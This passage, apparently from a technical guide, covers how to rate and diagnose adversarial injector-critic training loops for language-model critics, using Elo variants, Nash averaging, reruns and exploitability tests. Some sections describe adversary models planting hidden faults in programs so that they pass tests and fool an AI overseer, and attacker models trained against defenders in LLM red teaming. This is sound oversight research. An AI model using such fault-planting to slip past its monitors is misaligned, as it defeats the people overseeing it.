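Loops can also come from pooling. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example in which three raters rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a trainer compares critics head to head, pooling the results across three types of flaw could create the same kind of loop. Comparing the critics separately on each type would remove it.

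### Giving each player more than one number

Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary rating r and adds a pair of numbers, a and b, that describe a player's style. The predicted log-odds that player i beats player j are

rᵢ − rⱼ + aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

For rock-paper-scissors, all three ratings are zero and the styles are points on a circle, a third of a turn apart, so each player has the same advantage over one neighbour and the same disadvantage against the other. The constructed cycle fits exactly if the critic and injector keep constant ratings and their styles move a third of a turn each round.

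Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on eight Go programs, three of which formed a loop. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70% of the time, the second version beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo gave the first version a 41% chance against the second and 58% against Zen, so its predicted favourite was wrong in both matchups. The extended ratings gave 72% and 46%, both on the correct side of 50%. Some of the improvement is automatic because the extra numbers were fitted to the same results.

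Bertrand and colleagues ran a harder test by hiding a fifth of the match-ups and predicting them. Their system gives each player a strength and a consistency, and multiplies the difference in strength by both players' consistencies. Across many games, it predicted the hidden results better than multidimensional Elo did, with fewer numbers per player. But on artificial tables that were half ordered and half cyclic, its typical error was 18 percentage points, hardly better than Elo's 19. Using four numbers per player instead of two cut the error to 5 points.

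Models that rate each checkpoint with several numbers need more data than models that use one. Tang and colleagues tested eight real data sets, including chess, tennis and comparisons of chatbots, and rejected the one-number model on all of them. Elo or a close relative still made the best predictions on most, because most pairs of players had never met and there was too little data to fit the models with more numbers. Those models did better on Hearthstone, a card game with only 27 types of deck and thousands of games for each. A full cross-checkpoint table is more like the Hearthstone data than the chess data, so a trainer who has one can reasonably try a model with more numbers.

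*Online Learning of Counter Categories and Ratings in PvP Games* (2025) describes another option, which keeps a single rating for each player but also learns which groups of players counter which others. Types of flaw could be a natural starting point for these groups, though the method was designed for ordinary games.

### Nash averaging and duplicate checkpoints

Elo ratings also depend on how many similar players are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues start with three players in a loop, each of which beats the next 90% of the time. All three are rated 0. Adding an exact copy of the third player lowers the first player's rating to −63 and raises the second's to +63, because the second player now has two opponents it usually beats.

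Saved checkpoints are often nearly identical. In a single turn of the constructed cycle, storing injector 0's bank twice would put critic 1 about 80 points above critic 2. A trainer who saves more checkpoints while the injector is writing arithmetic slips will therefore favour critics that are good at catching them.

Nash averaging removes this effect by choosing the opponents' weights through a game. Two imaginary managers each pick a mixture of players to get the best average log-odds of winning against the other's mixture. At equilibrium, neither manager can do better by changing its mixture. If there are several such mixtures, the method uses the most evenly spread one. A player's score is its average log-odds against that mixture.

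In rock-paper-scissors, each player gets a weight of one third and a score of zero. Adding a second copy of scissors splits that third between the two copies and leaves all the scores at zero. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents another method unaffected by copies.

For a cross-checkpoint table, one manager would pick critics and the other banks. Under steady progress, all the weight goes to the newest critic and newest bank. In the cycle, the weight spreads evenly over the three kinds of critic, which suggests keeping one of each.

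But the weights can change abruptly. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, a tiny change in the results moves the best mixture from an even split between two players to one player alone, so noise in a few cells could have the same effect. They also warn that the method's reliability depends on the quality of its data. The method gives the most weight to the hardest opponents, which could be banks full of harmless alterations, so the trainer should audit the banks first.

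### Ratings for saved generators and discriminators

The closest precedent for rating an injector-critic run comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes artificial images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) saved 20 generators and 20 discriminators from one training run on photographs of house numbers. They played every generator against every discriminator and rated them all with Glicko2, an Elo-style system that also tracks uncertainty.

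Each match included real and generated images, and the generator won a point whenever the discriminator misjudged either kind. A discriminator therefore couldn't get a top rating by calling everything fake. The same design would work for critics, though an injector would gain points for false alarms it didn't cause.

The generators' ratings rose during training, much as a separate score based on an image classifier did. The ratings also worked on drawings of apples, where the classifier-based score was unreliable and was highest for the untrained generator. In a larger tournament of models from several runs, the ratings mostly agreed with a standard measure of the distance between real and generated images.

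Olsson and colleagues then left out matches between checkpoints from distant parts of the run, which they present as a way to save computation. The ratings still tracked the generator's improvement, while its average win rate did not. The shortcut worked because the full tournament already showed steady progress. On a cycling run, it could produce the false climb in the table above, so anyone training an injector and critic should always include some matches between distant checkpoints.

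Several of their problems apply to critics too:

- *Lack of variety went unpunished.* Discriminators judged one image at a time, so a generator could earn a high rating by repeating itself. An injector that has collapsed onto one hard type of flaw could do the same.
- *Some judges stopped being useful.* On a simple task, the generator became nearly perfect, and discriminators from then on gave no useful verdicts. Discriminators trained against ten past generators could still judge the old ones, and ratings based on their verdicts matched the generator's true accuracy better.
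- *Gaps depended on the judges.* In one tournament, real images rated only slightly above the best generated ones. In an earlier version with differently built discriminators, the gap was much larger. Ratings from different tournaments aren't comparable.
- *Unfamiliar input confused the judges.* Images almost entirely covered by black rectangles lost fewer points than images with a few small ones. A discriminator has no particular reason to reject something unlike anything it has seen.

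### Ratings for AI overseers

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) applied two-population Elo to language models that oversee other models. It gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary, and fitted both jointly to the whole table of win rates. None of the models were trained against each other, but one of the four games closely resembles error injection. In that game, the adversary adds a hidden fault to a correct program. The program must still pass its original tests, fail on an input that the adversary chooses, and get past the overseer.

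In Engels and colleagues' study, adversaries' ratings rose steeply with general ability because more capable models produced working faults more often. An adversary also lost if it failed to produce a working fault in five attempts. Among working faults, those from more capable models were no more likely to fool the overseer. The second round of Chen and colleagues' training showed the same pattern, and in both cases a single rating for all attempts would hide it. The strongest model tested was a version of GPT-4o, so current models may behave differently.

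The overseers' ratings have a similar weakness. As the paper describes this game, overseers judged only programs with hidden faults, so an overseer that flagged everything would have received the highest rating.

### What to publish with a rating

*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025), a study of agents that improve through dialogue, reports sequential Elo ratings along with two further analyses, partly because Elo can't represent a loop. For an injector-critic run, a rating curve should come with the following:

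- *The cross-checkpoint table*, with the number of flaws in each cell and a note of which cells the fit used.
- *The prediction error on cells left out of the fit*, including pairs of checkpoints from distant rounds. Error on the fitted cells isn't enough, since it was zero for the false climb.
- *The anchor*, including which frozen bank it is and what rating it has. The bank should stay available so that others can rate new critics on the same scale.
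- *An interval for each rating's distance from the anchor*, from resampling whole problems. A single bank of 200 flaws fixes a critic's rating only to within about 48 points either way when the catch rate is near 50%.
- *Each critic's false alarm rate and each injector's pass rate*, because the ratings cover only verdicts on valid flaws.

The prediction error also helps interpret a flat curve. If the models have stopped changing, equal ratings predict the table well. In the constructed cycle, equal ratings are wrong by 15 percentage points on average, so something is changing that the ratings can't show. Hamilton and colleagues' more formal statistic compares the size of the cyclic part with that of the part that ratings explain. In their simulations it took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle, though it pointed in the right direction much sooner. It also grows with the size of the table.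 For the constructed cycle it is 5.9 over six rounds and 10.8 over twelve, so it is only useful for comparing runs with the same number of checkpoints.

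## Finding the cause of a warning sign

A single measurement rarely identifies a problem, but comparing several rules out some causes. Distinguishing between the remaining causes requires a controlled rerun, in which the trainer goes back to a saved checkpoint, changes one part of the loop and trains again.

### Reading the measurements together

The table gives the pattern to expect from each condition, based on how each failure works rather than on a collection of real failures. The valid share is the share of accepted flaws that an audit finds to be real. The forgetting score is averaged over old flaw banks, and a positive score means lost skill. The last column marks the conditions that these five readings can't reliably separate.

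| Condition | Injector's win rate | Valid share | Effective flaw types | d′ on natural errors | Forgetting score | Hard to tell from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy training | Middling | Steady | Steady or slowly falling | Rising | Zero or below | Early collapse |
| Collapse | Often middling | Steady | Falling | Levels off, then falls | Rising, mostly on abandoned types | Healthy training, cycling, imbalance |
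| Cycling | Middling or saw-tooth | Steady | Steady, but the commonest type changes | Flat or wavering | High on some banks, and on different ones each round | Collapse |
| Drift | Middling | Steady | Steady | Rises, then falls | Zero or below | Bad labels |
| Imbalance (critic ahead) | Near 0% | Steady | Any | Flat | Near zero | Collapse |
| Bad labels | Rising | Falling | Any | Flat or falling | Any | Drift |

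Early collapse looks like healthy training because the critic is still improving. The critic's catch rate on each stored error type usually distinguishes the two without any further training. Collapse and cycling look the same until the injector returns to an error type it had abandoned, so telling them apart may take several more rounds.

Collapse and imbalance can occur together. An injector that writes only one type of flaw will almost never win once the critic has mastered that type. Saved checkpoints show which problem came first, which affects the remedy because a better-matched opponent won't help much if the injector still writes only one type of flaw.

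Drift and bad labels both lower d′. The audit should distinguish them, but small audits are imprecise. For example, if the share of accepted flaws that are harmless rises from 5% to 10%, comparing two audits of 200 flaws each will miss the change about half the time.

### An invented run, from alarm to decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A trainer runs an injector-critic loop for six rounds. After each round, the trainer audits 200 accepted flaws, tests the critic on 500 natural errors and 500 correct solutions, and runs it on the banks of all earlier injectors.

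| Round | Injector's win rate | Valid share | Effective flaw types | d′ on natural errors | Forgetting score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 94% | 4.5 | 0.95 | −10 |
| 2 | 39% | 95% | 4.4 | 1.10 | −7 |
| 3 | 40% | 94% | 4.1 | 1.21 | −4 |
| 4 | 41% | 93% | 2.9 | 1.24 | 1 |
| 5 | 39% | 94% | 2.3 | 1.13 | 6 |
| 6 | 40% | 93% | 2.0 | 0.99 | 11 |

The first warning sign appears in round 4, when the effective number of flaw types falls from 4.1 to 2.9. The win rate shows no warning sign in any round.

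In round 4, the narrowing could be harmless, so the trainer checks the critic on each type in the round 0 bank. The critic has improved on most types, but it catches 25 of the 50 missing-case flaws, down from 37 in round 2. Missing cases have also dropped from 20% of the injector's output to 3%. The injector has nearly stopped producing a type that the critic is forgetting, which suggests either collapse or the start of a cycle. The average forgetting score barely shows this, because gains on other types offset the loss. Since d′ hasn't fallen, the trainer continues training. If the models are cycling, missing cases should soon return to the injector's output.

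The round 5 results support continuing for one more round. Missing cases haven't returned. d′ is 0.08 lower than in round 3, but this could be chance. With a test set of this size, the 95% margin of error on a change in d′ is about 0.15 if about 15% of verdicts differ between the two checkpoints.

In round 6, the trainer stops and reruns. Missing cases are still rare, and d′ is 0.22 lower than in round 3. The trainer compares with round 3 because it came just before the alarm, and comparing with round 4, which had the highest score, would exaggerate the fall. The valid share has stayed steady, which makes bad labels unlikely, so collapse is the main suspected cause.

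The trainer goes back to the round 3 checkpoints and trains four versions for three rounds, with three random seeds each. Freezing a model means keeping its parameters fixed while the other trains.

| Version | Effective flaw types at the end | d′ at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.2, 1.9, 2.5 | 1.01, 0.94, 1.08 |
| Injector frozen | 4.1 (fixed) | 1.24, 1.18, 1.27 |
| Critic frozen | 1.8, 2.3, 2.0 | 1.21 (fixed) |
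| Both train, with 30% of the critic's flaws from old banks | 2.6, 2.2, 2.7 | 1.33, 1.26, 1.36 |

The unchanged version declines all three times, so the original run wasn't just unlucky. The injector narrows even when the critic is frozen, so the narrowing doesn't require the critic to change. With the injector frozen, the critic stays at about its round 3 level, so the damage comes from what the later injectors write rather than from more training alone. Adding old flaws doesn't stop the narrowing, but the critic still improves.

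The trainer rolls both models back to round 3 and includes old flaws in training from then on. If the unchanged reruns had stayed healthy, the trainer could have continued from one of them instead. If the critic had declined against the frozen injector too, the trainer would have checked the critic's own training settings next. And if the injector had been winning only about 10% of games, the trainer could have tried pairing it with an older critic, as Chen and colleagues did.

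Reaching a decision this way takes a lot of training. The reruns take 54 rounds, compared with 12 for the original run, counting each model's rounds separately.

### Freezing one side

Tava (2026) ran this kind of comparison on a related loop in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. An attacker model writes attacks on a defender model, and a judge marks each attack as a success or a failure. The attacker is rewarded only for success. Tava measured diversity as the average embedding distance between attacks written for the same task, divided by its value before training. The success rates below are against the untrained defender, so they are comparable across versions.

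| Version | Diversity at iteration 12 | Diversity at iteration 24 | Success rate at iteration 12 | Success rate at iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models train | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50.0% | 83.7% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Both train, attacker at half the learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16.3% | 53.4% |

The attacker narrowed sooner when the defender was frozen, which suggests that the defender blocking its options was not the only cause of the narrowing. Tava concludes that the narrowing probably comes from the success-only reward, which does not favour variety. In all 72 updates from three earlier runs, the successful attacks were also less varied than the full set. But Tava never changed the reward, so this explanation is still an inference. The direct test would be to add a reward for variety and see whether the attacks stay varied at the same success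 rate.

Training the defender seems to preserve diversity at iteration 12, but by iteration 24 it has only delayed the decline. Tava chose the measurements for iteration 12 before training began and treats later measurements as exploratory.

The comparison used only one run of each version. In three earlier runs, the ordinary version had diversities of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at iteration 12, so its 0.891 here looks unusually high. Compared with all four ordinary runs, a value as extreme as the frozen version's 0.496 would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The frozen version also moved much further from its starting model in its first two updates, which could have made its diversity start falling sooner.

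Halving the learning rate tests whether large updates cause the problem. Here the problem doesn't require them, because the half-rate attacker made only small updates and still lost almost 30% of its diversity. Its diversity score of 0.995 at iteration 12 is misleading, because it had learned much less by then. Among checkpoints with success rates of 40% to 50%, average diversity was 0.93 for the ordinary version, 0.75 for the half-rate version and 0.68 for the frozen one. Each average covers at most four checkpoints, but the ranking shows why slower runs need to be compared at equal progress as well as at equal numbers of updates.

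Freezing can also separate two jobs that one model does. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), a proposer writes tool-use tasks and a solver attempts them. The solver both learns from the tasks and determines the proposer's reward. One rerun froze the copy of the solver that determined the reward, while the solver itself kept training. The figures below are averages over seven test sets.

| Version | Average score | Loss compared with the full loop |
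|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.2% | 6.5 points |
| Full loop | 66.7% | none |
| Proposer frozen | 64.1% | 2.5 points |
| Copy that determines the reward frozen | 63.7% | 3.0 points |
| Both frozen | 63.5% | 3.2 points |

The paper gives 64.6% for the frozen proposer, but its seven scores average 64.1%. Freezing both models lowers the score by 3.2 points, less than the 5.5-point sum of the losses from freezing each alone, so a trainer can't use single freezes to work out how much of a problem comes from each model. About half of the loop's gain remains with both frozen. More than half of the frozen proposer's loss comes from a ten-point drop on one test set, and the table has no error bars.

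Training against an outdated opponent hurt here but seemed to help Chen and colleagues, so whether to use the latest version probably depends on how one-sided the games have become.

Freezing is harder to interpret when one model plays both roles. When Wei and colleagues trained their model only to plant bugs, its performance got worse. Training it only to repair stored bugs worked less well than training it to do both. They attribute part of the advantage to what the model learns by planting bugs, such as which tests cover which behaviour. Removing that role removes this practice as well as the changing supply of bugs, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

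Even when the injector and critic are separate models, a frozen injector is an imperfect control because the critic may overfit to it, as Yang and colleagues' critic seems to have done in its second round. If a critic gets worse whether or not the injector is frozen, the causes may differ between the two runs.

### Training a fresh critic on late flaws

When a critic stops improving, either the flaws have become less useful or the critic can no longer learn from them. To help tell which, the trainer can train two fresh copies of the original critic, one on early flaws and the other on the same number of late ones, and test both on natural errors. If the copy trained on late flaws does just as well, the problem probably lies in the old critic or its training settings.

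Dineen and colleagues ran a similar test on the mathematics problems from their proposer-solver loop. They had GPT-5-mini independently solve each problem from the final round of their 8-billion-parameter runs. They kept only the problems where its answer matched the proposer's, about 20% to 31% of each set, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on what remained of each set.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, the untrained model scored 30.1%, the model trained on problems from the ordinary loop scored 38.2%, and the one trained on problems from the vocabulary-dropout loop scored 41.3%. Both sets were therefore useful for training, even the one from the loop that had narrowed. The dropout set's advantage can't come from a solver that had adapted to its proposer, because the answers had passed an outside check and the learner was new.

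The size of that advantage is uncertain. Almost half of it comes from a 40-problem benchmark, on which one model solved 20 problems and the other 16. The results have no error bars, and Dineen and colleagues do not say whether the verified sets were the same size. They also compared two loops at the same round, rather than early and late problems from one loop, so the test doesn't show whether either set had become less useful over time.

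Good results with a fresh learner don't guarantee good results in a live loop. When Dineen and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter proposer with a 4-billion-parameter solver, a milder form of dropout lowered the solver's average score from 38.8% to 37.4%. They suggest that the proposer had trouble matching its problems to a weaker solver, a difficulty that doesn't arise with a finished set of problems.

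### Comparing injectors with the same judges

A related test gives flaws from two injectors to the same unchanged models. *SWE-growth* compared bugs from a frozen injector with bugs from a trained one. A student model and a stronger, frozen teacher model each made four attempts to repair each bug.

| Result | Frozen injector | Trained injector |
|---|---|---|
| Student repairs the bug every time | 8.7% | 24.0% |
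| Teacher repairs the bug every time | 39.1% | 60.0% |
| Teacher does better, among bugs the student repairs only sometimes | 6 of 10 | 9 of 9 |

Training seems to have made the bugs easier, but the change from 6 of 10 to 9 of 9 is in the intended direction. *SWE-growth* rewards the injector not just for defeating the student but for bugs the student could learn from, mostly those on which the teacher does better.

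The evidence is weak, though. The percentages fit samples of 23 and 25 bugs. If those were the sample sizes, a gap as large as the one between 8.7% and 24.0% would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The 9 of 9 result is somewhat stronger, because a result that extreme would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

For an injector-critic loop, the same comparison needs a critic that neither injector trained against. Otherwise, an injector that had specialised against the critic used for the comparison would seem better than it is.

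### Training a fresh injector against a frozen critic

All the tests so far use opponents from the original run or small variations on it. To look for weaknesses the run never exposed, the trainer can freeze the critic and train a new injector solely to beat it. The new injector's win rate on valid flaws estimates how beatable the critic is.

In game theory, an agent's exploitability is how much its worst-case opponent can gain against it. Finding that opponent exactly is infeasible in large games, so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) trains an opponent with search and reinforcement learning instead. The trained opponent learned to exploit even an AlphaZero agent.

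Repeating this test for several checkpoints can show progress that the in-loop win rate doesn't show. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes the test for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Opponents trained to beat an early checkpoint won about 1.0 unit per round, while those trained to beat more advanced checkpoints won about 0.25, so Solly had become harder to beat.

The result is only a lower bound. If a new injector fools the critic with 35% of its valid flaws, a better injector might fool it more often. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) makes this point about its own test. Its main agent was too slow to train against, so the researchers trained an imitation of it and then trained an opponent against the imitation. That opponent scored at least 42% in a seven-player game where equal players would average 14%. A trainer with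 a slow critic could use the same shortcut, though some of the weaknesses it finds may exist only in the imitation.

A critic can be hard to beat without being good. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) gives the example of players who follow prearranged moves and unite against anyone who deviates, which makes them hard to exploit, though they may play badly. Similarly, a critic that flags everything catches every injected error but also flags correct work, so a result showing that a critic is hard to beat should be reported with its false alarm rate.

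For an injector-critic loop, the test could work as follows:

1. Freeze the critic, including the threshold at which it flags an item.
2. Train several new injectors with the same budget, and start at least one from a different base model. Starting from the run's latest injector is cheaper but tends to find flaws like those the run already produced.
3. Choose the strongest injector on one set of problems and report its win rate on another.
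4. Audit its wins for harmless alterations.
5. Plot its win rate during training. If the curve is still rising at the end, the critic is probably more beatable than the final figure suggests.

### Separating the validity check from the reward

Bad results can come from the training data or from the reward, so a rerun should vary the two separately. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Survive or Collapse*, using a proposer that writes Python programs and a solver that predicts their output. A filter admits a program to the training data only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward depends either on the true output or on how many of its other attempts give the same answer.

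With the filter, the solver's accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%, whichever reward it received. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1% in all four versions. If the filter made no difference, the three filtered versions would take the top three places only 1 time in 35. Each version seems to have run only once, but the effect is large and consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

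Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the filter, but their second experiment limits that claim. It used a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near the untrained model's 53%, while those rewarded for agreement fell to 38% and 18%. The reward therefore matters too, at least when the environment rules out ambiguous tasks.

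They also let a fixed fraction of the rejected programs through. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was 65.1% at 20% and fell to 0.4% at 40%, so the gap gave the earlier warning. Someone training a critic could watch for a similar gap between the critic's accuracy measured against the automatic labels and its accuracy measured against the audit. The 5% isn't equivalent to a 5% harmless share, because it is a fraction of the rejected programs rather than of the training data.

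The control needs care, as one rerun by Pu and colleagues shows. They trained with the strict filter for 150 steps, then resumed from the checkpoint with 5% of rejected programs let through. By step 450, accuracy was 42.0%, against 67.4% for the strict run. Yet letting 5% through from the start had done almost no harm. The drop could be due to chance, or to the restart itself, since the strict run seems to have trained without interruption. Restarting the strict run from the same checkpoint would have separated these explanations.

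### How many runs a causal claim needs

To claim that a change caused an improvement, the trainer has to know how much runs with the same settings differ. Using the same seed may not remove that variation. Tava's ordinary and frozen versions had the same seed and identical settings for the first two iterations, yet their diversities already differed by 0.16.

The number of runs depends on the size of the difference compared with the standard deviation between identical runs. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level, the trainer needs about:

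| Difference, in standard deviations between runs | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 17 |

Three runs of each version are therefore a reasonable minimum for a large effect, and five are safer. In Tava's four ordinary runs, diversity at iteration 12 had a standard deviation of 0.09. With that spread, three runs of each version would probably be enough to confirm a difference of 0.27, which is about the gap between the frozen run and the average ordinary run. Confirming a difference of 0.10 would take about 14 runs of each. Earlier runs with the same settings help estimate the spread, but the new versions still need repeating.

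Published error bars often don't show how much results would vary if training were repeated. *SWE-growth*, for example, computes its error bars by testing the same trained model with three evaluation seeds. Its reruns are otherwise well designed, because all the variants in a round start from the same checkpoint and train for only one round. Leaving out the teacher's example repairs lowered the score on a benchmark of real software problems by 1.7 points in the first round but only 0.3 in the second. If that difference is real, the source of the gains changed during the run, which is a reason to start reruns close to where the warning sign appeared.

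### What to keep when compute is short

Most trainers don't have the resources for 54 rounds of reruns. Saving checkpoints of both models, including round 0 and a few from the first round, matters most because nearly every other check can then wait until something looks wrong. Logging the win rate, the pass rate and the variation in rewards adds almost no overhead.

The next priority is a fixed set of natural errors and correct work. In the invented run, testing a checkpoint on this set takes 1,000 verdicts. Running the newest critic on two old banks of 200 flaws each adds 400 verdicts and catches most serious forgetting. A team can cut the full cross-checkpoint table, the ratings and the half-rate rerun first. Audits can wait until there is an alarm, provided the trainer has stored the flaws.

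A trainer who only wants a better critic can often skip the diagnosis and test a remedy. After an alarm, the trainer can go back to the last good checkpoint and train two versions, one unchanged and one with old flaws added to the training data. If the critic is weak on natural errors, reference bugs may work better than old flaws. One run of each can guide a decision about this critic but can't support a general claim about the cause. If there is compute left for one more test, the best one is probably to train a fresh injector against the critic that the trainer plans to use.
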